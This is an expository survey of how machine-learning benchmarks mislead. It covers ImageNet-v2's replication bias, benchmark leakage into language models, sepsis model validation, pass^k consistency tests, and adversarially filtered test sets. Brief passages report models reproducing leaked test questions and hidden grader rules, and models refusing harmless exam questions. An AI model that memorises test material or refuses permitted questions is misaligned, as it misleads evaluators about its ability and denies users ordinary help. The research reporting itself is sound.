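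5. They looked through the result and removed photos with wrong labels.

Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new photos. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With this many photos, the 95% confidence interval around a score is at most about one point either way, so chance can't explain the drop.

Tuning to the old test didn't seem to explain the drop either, because the ranking of the models hardly changed and the better models lost slightly less. On average, the new accuracy was 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model that scored 60% on the old test would score about 46% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%. The pattern was stronger on CIFAR-10, a smaller image test that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, where each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. But they note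 that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

They suspected that the new photos were harder, and showed with a simple model how this could produce the pattern. Give each photo a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each image model a skill $s$. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the normal curve $\Phi$, the accuracy on the whole test is

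$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, raising the average difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a model with skill 1.5 from 86% to 76%, and that of a model with skill 0.8 from 71% to 58%. The more skilled model still ranks higher and loses less accuracy, even though neither model was tuned to a test set. Recht and colleagues offer this model of skill and difficulty only as an illustration.

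Better evidence came from two further test sets, which they drew from the same candidate photos by different rules:

| How they chose the photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original spread of frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Require a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

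All three sets contained correctly labelled photos from the same website, yet average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. A benchmark's makers could defend any of the three rules. Choosing a rule after seeing the scores would have let them report either a large failure of robustness or none.

### A flaw in the matching

The first rule was meant to make the new photos as easy to recognise as the old ones, and it appeared to work. In the same tasks, the new photos had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the originals. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new photos were less recognisable, and that this accounted for most of the drop.

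About ten workers can give only a rough estimate of what share of people would select a photo. Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

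Many of the unfiltered Flickr photos didn't show the category clearly, whereas the ImageNet photos had already passed a similar selection years earlier. When nine out of ten workers selected a photo, chance was therefore more likely to have raised the count if the photo came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet. This is regression to the mean, and each group regresses towards its own average.

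Engstrom and colleagues calculated the effect in a simplified case. Let $s$ be the share of all possible workers who would select a photo. Suppose $s$ follows a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution among the Flickr photos and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which leans towards higher values, among the ImageNet photos. If $n$ workers judge each photo and the matching uses their counts, the new test set has the distribution

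$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

Suppose $k$ of the $n$ workers select a Flickr photo. The matching keeps the photo with probability proportional to the frequency of that count among ImageNet photos divided by its frequency among Flickr photos. With these two distributions, the ratio is proportional to $\alpha+k$. A photo with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ selections on average, so its chance of entering the test set is proportional to $\alpha+ns$. The $ns$ part favours recognisable photos, as intended, but the constant $\alpha$ lets in photos regardless of how recognisable they are, which produces the second term of the formula.

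With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 71% of the new set follows the intended distribution and 29% follows the distribution of the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the first share to 91%. No finite number of workers would remove the error entirely, even though each worker's judgement is unbiased. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are illustrative, so the 29% isn't an estimate for ImageNet-v2.

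Engstrom and colleagues showed all the new photos and a sample of the originals to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new photos, so the new photos, which had scored slightly higher in the first study, now scored 4.5 points lower. Both figures were higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with a good record.

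Those changes might have affected the comparison too, so they also went back to the original data. They repeated the matching with five of the workers' judgements per photo and set the rest aside. The five judgements overstated the frequency by two to three points compared with the rest. The drop in accuracy also grew from 12 points to 14 when they used five workers instead of ten, as the theory predicts.

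Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how the models would have scored if the new photos had been as recognisable as the old ones. Reweighting the new photos by the 40 workers' judgements reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 judgements are noisy too, and two methods of allowing for the remaining noise reduced the drop further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. They report the 3.6-point figure, with a margin of 1.5 points either way. That figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the cruder reweighting explains about half the drop.

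The correction also weakened the evidence that tuning to the old test didn't cause the drop. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.01 points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09. The newer models still didn't lose more than the older ones, but they no longer clearly lost less. The remaining 3.6-point drop might come from tuning, from real differences between the photos, or from further flaws in the matching. For example, the correction doesn't account for workers who select more of everything.

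### Are the new photos harder for people?

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) bears on the dispute, although it isn't presented as a reply. Its team includes all four people who wrote the earlier ImageNet-v2 paper. The researchers trained five people to use all 1,000 categories, with the help of a 400-page guide and a judge from dog competitions. The five people then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new photos in random order. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than one percentage point, while the image models' accuracy was five to eight points lower on the new photos.

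The five wrote the study themselves, and three of them had seen the test photos while preparing the answer key. Those three waited six months before the test, hoping to forget the photos. The other two had not seen the photos before, and their accuracy was just as stable.

These results are compatible with the correction. The new photos are harder to recognise at a glance, which is roughly how the online workers had to judge them, but a trained person who takes time labels as many correctly as in the original set. Engstrom and colleagues explain why the two sets differ, and Shankar and colleagues show that the difference needn't lower accuracy. The original claim that models lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on equivalent photos was therefore wrong, but the models did have a weakness that trained people don't.

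Part of the drop also came from the scoring. Shankar and colleagues accepted any correct label for a photo with several objects, while the first study accepted only the recorded one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the original drop to ImageNet-v2 having more such photos. Scoring can't explain the whole drop, since models still lost at least five points when any correct label counted. We also can't add the effect of scoring to that of the noisy matching, because fewer workers may select a photo with several objects.

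ImageNet-v2 remains in use. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 image models averaged 72% on the whole set.

### Natural and synthetic changes

Replicating a test set takes much more work than altering the old photos. A tester can add blur, noise or artificial fog to thousands of images in minutes. The altered images would be a useful substitute for a new test set if models that cope with these synthetic changes also coped with new photographs.

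*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The synthetic changes included deliberate attacks and 38 kinds of image corruption. The natural tests used unmodified images, including ImageNet-v2, photos of objects in unusual settings and video frames.

They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. In their example, one model gets 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the changed one, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points where the first loses five. They therefore ask whether a model beats the score that its ordinary accuracy would predict:

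$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed test, and $\beta$ is the prediction, which they fitted to 78 models trained in the standard way. They call $\rho$ effective robustness. A training method can raise $\rho$ while making a model worse on both tests, if accuracy on the ordinary test falls far enough, so they also check whether the method improves accuracy on the changed test.

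Many training methods made models more robust to corruptions, but these gains rarely carried over to new photographs. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-v2 was only 0.24. So an X-ray model that withstands artificial blur may still fail on images from a different scanner.

There were some exceptions. Models trained to resist small pixel changes were more consistent across neighbouring video frames than predicted, by 6.7 points on average on one test and 4.9 on another. But they tended to be less accurate overall, and on the first test they did worse on the changed frames than comparable models without that training. Training on much larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural tests, though not for every model. In the best case on ImageNet-v2, accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

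Taori and colleagues found that some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted the natural results better than the average across corruptions did. They don't conclude that synthetic tests are useless, and they note that they covered only a few of the ways real images can differ.

### Newly written questions for language models

The text that language models learn from, much of it from the internet, can include published test questions and their answers. A model may therefore have seen the test even if its developers never used its test scores to tune it. Testing the model on newly written questions can reveal this.

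An early example is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to imitate GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a further check, they removed more problems so that the answers had about the same range of sizes as in GSM8k. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained. The selection didn't depend on any model's score, so it couldn't favour or penalise a particular model.

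Several checks compared the difficulty of the new problems with that of GSM8k's. People shown five problems, one of them new, identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. The time trial is too small to detect a slight difference, but none of the checks suggested that the new problems were harder.

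The worst models scored about eight points lower on the new problems than on the old ones. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did better on the old set, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems, a gap of up to about three points for a single model could be due to chance, so the pattern across model families is more convincing than any single model's result. Models that were more likely to produce the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorization contributed to the gap.

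Even the affected models could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems. A model whose score didn't drop may also have seen the old problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from leaked questions. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

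School competitions provide free new questions every year. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 language models on recent mathematics competitions, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition. Many models did better on the 2024 edition than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10 to 20%. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one hard edition could lower every score, but leaked questions are a plausible explanation. *VeRA* (2026) found a similar effect using automatically generated variants, on which AIME scores fell 13.2 points more than scores on a control set. *MathArena* also found that versions of some problems in new competitions had already appeared online, though these were mostly easy and didn't change the overall results.

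Another approach is to replace the test regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes tests built from six months of new scientific papers in eight fields. A program cuts the papers into fragments to make tasks in which models put pieces in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. Further editions followed for 2025 and 2026. Each edition is useful for a limited time, because only models that finished training before its papers appeared are certain not to have trained on them.

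Leaks have become easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a further test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its recorded answer, and neither was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8k and 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% and 9.1%, respectively.

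The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. Across 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The recalculated score can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It can also overestimate it, because a model may remember a question without writing it out. New questions of the same kind would better measure what ERNIE can do.

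The same study also tested finished models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may have made the tasks harder, so the drops don't prove that the models had memorised the originals. More specific evidence of memorisation by Kimi-K3.1-Pro came from a musical task. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden scoring program. When they had it solve 63 tasks from the same benchmark in the normal way, it stated what looked like hidden scoring rules on nine of them. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one.

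### Evidence from use

Testing a model on a new sample from the original source shows how well it performs on more cases of the same kind. A hospital needs to know how well the model performs on the hospital's own patients, and the two results can differ greatly.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores for 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

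Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. In just 183 cases, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, which is where an alert could have helped most.

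The study covered one health system, and others might get different results. Wong and colleagues also used their own definition of sepsis, which combined public health criteria with diagnosis codes, so part of the gap may come from that difference in definition. Whatever the cause, the hospitals in Michigan would have had to deal with the missed cases and false alarms.

Inputs can also change depending on who supplies them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written, then said what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use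 any source they liked.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Both tests used the same medical problems but gave the models different inputs. Participants often left out important details, and they didn't always adopt a model's correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict these failures. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or less. Even with these limitations, the 94.9% score is not a good forecast of what happens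 when the public uses a model, because it was measured without users.

### Rare and hostile inputs

Even a representative sample gives little information about rare cases. Suppose one chest X-ray in 5,000 shows a particular dangerous condition. A new test of 10,000 X-rays will contain two examples on average, with about a 14% chance of containing none. A model that always misses the condition would lose only about 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. If a certain kind of error never occurs in 10,000 random cases, the tester can be 95% confident only that it happens in fewer than about one in 3,300 cases.

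The hospital can collect 300 X-rays that show the condition and report the results on them separately. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to test. Including these X-rays in the overall score also requires care, because the condition would be far more common in the test than among the patients.

Hostile inputs are a different problem because they depend on the model. An attacker tries inputs, sees how the model responds and keeps the ones that work, so a sample collected before the model's release won't contain the attacks people later develop against it. A sample from actual use will contain only attacks people have tried so far, and the tester may not recognise them.

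Good results on new natural inputs don't show that a model resists adversarial inputs. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, doing better than expected on the new photographs in ImageNet-v2 (effective robustness) had a correlation of only −0.05 with robustness to deliberate pixel changes.

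## Repeating and rewording the same questions

A fresh set of questions shows how well a model does on average, but not whether it would get the same question right twice. A tester can check this by rerunning the same question, or by keeping the task fixed and changing only the wording, the names and numbers, or the layout. The reruns also serve as a control for the three kinds of change. A developer who reports every run and wording, not just the best, avoids the winner's curse.

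### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines reruns and variants in a test of questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a first prompt, called the seed, and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the seed comes with a picture of coloured lettering, and the model has to name the colour of the second letter in each word. The variants use other pictures of coloured lettering and require the colours of the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. These variants differ more than reworded questions would, since the picture and the right answer both change, and finding second consonants may be a little harder than finding second letters. In other families, the model counts objects, follows arrows or sorts a list.

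Google researchers started with 315 families. Four people answered each seed with pen and paper, without a calculator or search engine. The researchers dropped any family whose seed fewer than three people got right, which left 251. They then audited the prompts and removed another 115 families because of ambiguous pictures, wrong recorded answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original task.

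They ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

### One success or no failures

Two metrics summarise several tries at one prompt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right. It suits programming, where a developer can generate several programs and use automatic tests to find one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ tries are right. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work where every customer should get a correct answer.

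If a model got $c$ of $n$ runs right, we can estimate both by imagining that we draw $k$ of those runs at random, without repeats:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. With $k=1$, both formulas give $c/n$, the ordinary accuracy. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the model always succeeds or always fails.

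For a family of four prompts, numbered $j=1$ to $4$, Kelly and colleagues combine the results like this:

$$\text{family pass@}k=1-\prod_{j=1}^{4}\big(1-\text{pass@}k_j\big),\qquad \text{family pass\textasciicircum}k=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\text{pass\textasciicircum}k_j.$$

Their main measure is family pass^4, the chance that four tries at each of the four prompts all succeed.

Suppose a model gets 6, 6, 6 and 5 of its six runs right on the four prompts of a family. Its average accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. Any four runs drawn from the first three prompts will all be right. For the last prompt, drawing four of the six runs leaves two out, and the one failure is among those two with probability 2/6. The chance that all 16 sampled tries succeed is therefore

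$$1\times1\times1\times\frac{\binom{5}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}=\frac{5}{15}=\frac13.$$

One failure in 24 runs has cut the family's score from 100% to 33%. The score for a single family is a noisy estimate. If the model's true chance on the last prompt were 5/6, it would get four new tries right $(5/6)^4$, or 48%, of the time. The formula gives 48% on average over many sets of six runs, so averaging over 136 families makes the result more reliable.

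### What the models got wrong

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. These are five of the 18 models:

| Model | Single try | Four tries at one prompt, all right | 16 tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
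| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The family measure magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family measure. Refusals account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points, because the researchers counted refusing to answer a harmless question as a failure.

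Every model scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. The scores are weak evidence for this because a model needs only one success in 16 tries to pass a family. A model that always solves three of a family's four prompts and never solves the fourth gets 100% on family pass@4 and 0% on family pass^4, even though its answers never vary between runs.

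About half of the models' shortfall on family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between runs. Its pass@4 of 97.9% is almost the same as its pass^4 of 97.5%, so it failed about 2% of the prompts nearly every time, and asking it again would rarely fix those errors.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the families included images. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the errors by cause. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the sorting, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%.

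More reasoning before answering helped much less on visual tasks than on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its family pass^4 from 69.9% to 66.8% on the visual tasks and from 97.5% to 55.1% on the others.

### Why different models fail the same prompts

If a model failed a prompt because it lacked the skill, it should tend to fail the other three prompts in the family too, but that tendency was weak. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of getting a single prompt right on all four attempts. If its failures on the four prompts were unrelated, it would score $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, on the family measure. It scored 80.5%. The top 12 models scored between 1.9 and 7.8 points above estimates calculated this way. When one of these models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts.

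Different models, however, often failed on the same prompt. In 122 of the families, at least two models failed at least one prompt, and in 83 of those families a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 failures combined.

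Both patterns make sense if the failures depend on details of individual prompts. Suppose a family is about counting keys, and a key is half hidden behind another in only one of its four pictures. Every model then has to deal with the hidden key in that same picture. Objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over contributed to 16% of the failed combinations of model and prompt.

A flawed prompt would produce the same patterns, since models would fail together on a picture whose recorded answer was wrong. The variant that 15 models failed had passed the audit, but the four people answered only the seeds, so nobody measured human accuracy on that variant.

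If two models share failures, one model checking the other's work will catch fewer errors than it would if they failed independently.

### Is 16 out of 16 a fair standard?

The researchers didn't hold people to this standard. Four different people answered each seed once, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds in the final test. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try, though their scores also cover the variants. The 90.8% probably overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four people got right. On all 315 original seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time.

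If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly and their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time ($0.908^{16}$). That is close to the weakest model's score. Real people might do better, because their mistakes probably cluster on certain tasks and they would remember questions they had already solved. But the study gives no evidence that people are more consistent than the leading models on these questions.

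The standard is more reasonable for a company that wants to run a model unattended and needs to know how often a long series of easy steps will finish without an error. Even then, 16 is an arbitrary number, and a model that failed at random just 1% of the time would score only about 85%. The company would learn more from the failure rate and whether the failures keep occurring on the same inputs.

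The failure rate on this exam also doesn't show how often models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of a panel of models had failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't make the questions typical.

The researchers also note that relying on one automated judge could have introduced errors or favoured models from the same company as the judge. A model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right, but it didn't review the answers marked right.

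### Changing names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and much-discussed study, turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their scores on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Scores also varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst set was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected the models were imitating solutions from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

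The reported gaps between sets are weaker evidence than they seem, because random errors alone would be enough to produce gaps of that size. If a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each problem right, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems would typically differ by about 16 points.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the 25 models. Its statistical model gives each template its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in their range. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer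 significant for four of the eight. Larger numbers were no longer a significant handicap when the models wrote a short program to do the calculation, so part of the apparent failure of reasoning was due to harder arithmetic.

The retest doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, since a comparison based on 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. The retest also covered only older open-weight models, none of them large.

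It also left out an experiment from the original study in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study, did significantly worse. The experiment tests whether a model can ignore a distraction, which is a different skill from handling new names.

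### Changing the format

In 2023, even changes to a prompt's formatting seemed to affect models' scores. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept each prompt's wording and changed only its punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering, such as "(A)" instead of "[A]". It tested ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

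The format could also decide which model won. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format. Someone comparing two models could pick a format that favours the model they prefer. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several plausible formats. Testers should use the same number of formats for every model, because adding formats can widen the range but never narrow it.

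Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with using an automated judge to score the model's written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates under probability-based scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point. The rankings of four open-weight models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

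Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to the choice of template than people had believed. This is convincing for average scores, but individual answers still changed in their human check. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, with one model per test and all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Researchers ranking models can mostly ignore these changes because they can cancel out in the average, but they matter to a user who asks a question only once.

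### Robustness tests can disagree

A model that passes one kind of robustness test may fail another. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 language models for particular tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested them in several ways.

They first looked at test sets from a different source than the training data. On 14 of the commonly used pairings of training and test data, at least one model was over 90% accurate on the original source and lost no more than three percentage points on the new one. On these tests alone, robustness looked like a solved problem.

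The models did much worse on CheckLists, collections of simple tests that each cover one basic skill, such as handling negation or synonyms. All the models for spotting duplicate questions were over 89% accurate on the standard test, but one scored only 51% on the CheckList. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement levelled off.

They also used contrast sets, which are made by editing a question slightly, usually in a way that changes the right answer. A model passes only if it gets every version right. One model, Flan-T5-11B, did much worse by this standard than on the original questions alone.

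These results are compatible because the tests reward different behaviour. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer, so a model that ignores most of the details may do well. The same model will fail on a contrast set, where the details determine the answer. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a model "passed robustness testing" unless it names the test.

### Does robustness follow from performance?

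In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, because a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six data sets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, which differed in wording, number of worked examples, added random characters and the model's randomness setting. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

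Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across combinations of model and data set. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95% to 97% accuracy, and they gave the same answer in all 24 configurations for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Both figures were lower on harder data sets.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that the models were far more consistent than chance would predict. But their chance estimate, 33% to 54% for the film reviews, is based on every review being equally hard. Some reviews are clear and others ambiguous, so almost any model would beat the estimate. The strong overall relationship also reflects the wide gap between easy and hard data sets, and it can hide differences between models on the same data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within about a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger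 model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%.

Humanity's First Exam supports part of the argument. Its 18 models rank in almost the same order by single-try accuracy as by family pass^4, although some agreement is inevitable because both scores come from the same answers. Consistency also depended on the task, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would expect. Gemini 4 Carbon was very reliable on mathematical and rule-following tasks but much less reliable on visual ones.

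The exam results don't support their advice to measure robustness less. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 96.1% of the time on a single try, about as often as the models in the film review test, but it scored only 79.1% on the family measure. The exam's questions came from known weak spots, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a developer who knew only the 96.1% figure couldn't tell whether the errors were scattered at random or always fell on the same few prompts, and the two problems need different fixes.

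The argument is even weaker for agents, which are models that use tools such as databases to carry out tasks in several steps. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test any agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose faster.

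Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score doesn't reward accuracy directly. For example, one part of it is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time gets 0. The score also covers rewording, tool faults and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They single out consistency between runs and the accuracy of stated confidence as most in need of work, so their findings are a stronger argument for repeating questions than for rewording them.

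## Test sets built from a model's failures

The X-ray company kept only the cases that its model got right. Test makers often do the reverse and keep only the cases that some model gets wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did for Humanity's First Exam. They usually do this because the old tests have become too easy to distinguish between good models. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a new set of expert questions, the leading language models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test.

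A test maker can collect a model's failures by searching ordinary photographs, by having people write questions while the model tries to answer them, or by deleting the easy cases from an existing set. With any of these methods, the model used to select the cases is certain to score low, because they were chosen for its failures.

### Photographs that fool a classifier

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photos on websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They chose 200 ImageNet categories distinct enough that confusing them would be a serious error. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image model, on ten crops of each photo, and deleted the photo if either version recognised the object in any crop or gave the right category a probability above 15%. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked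 out clear photos of a single subject by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained after the models' correct answers were removed, 1,452 after repeated mistakes were limited, and 80 after the selection by hand.

The set is adversarial because of how the researchers chose the photos, which are unaltered. Most attacks on image models instead use computed perturbations.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the 7,500 photos in ImageNet-A right. Ordinary models usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet photos from the same categories, and the researchers estimate that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A. Regression to the mean barely raised the new model's score, probably because the ten crops and the 15% limit had already removed the borderline photos.

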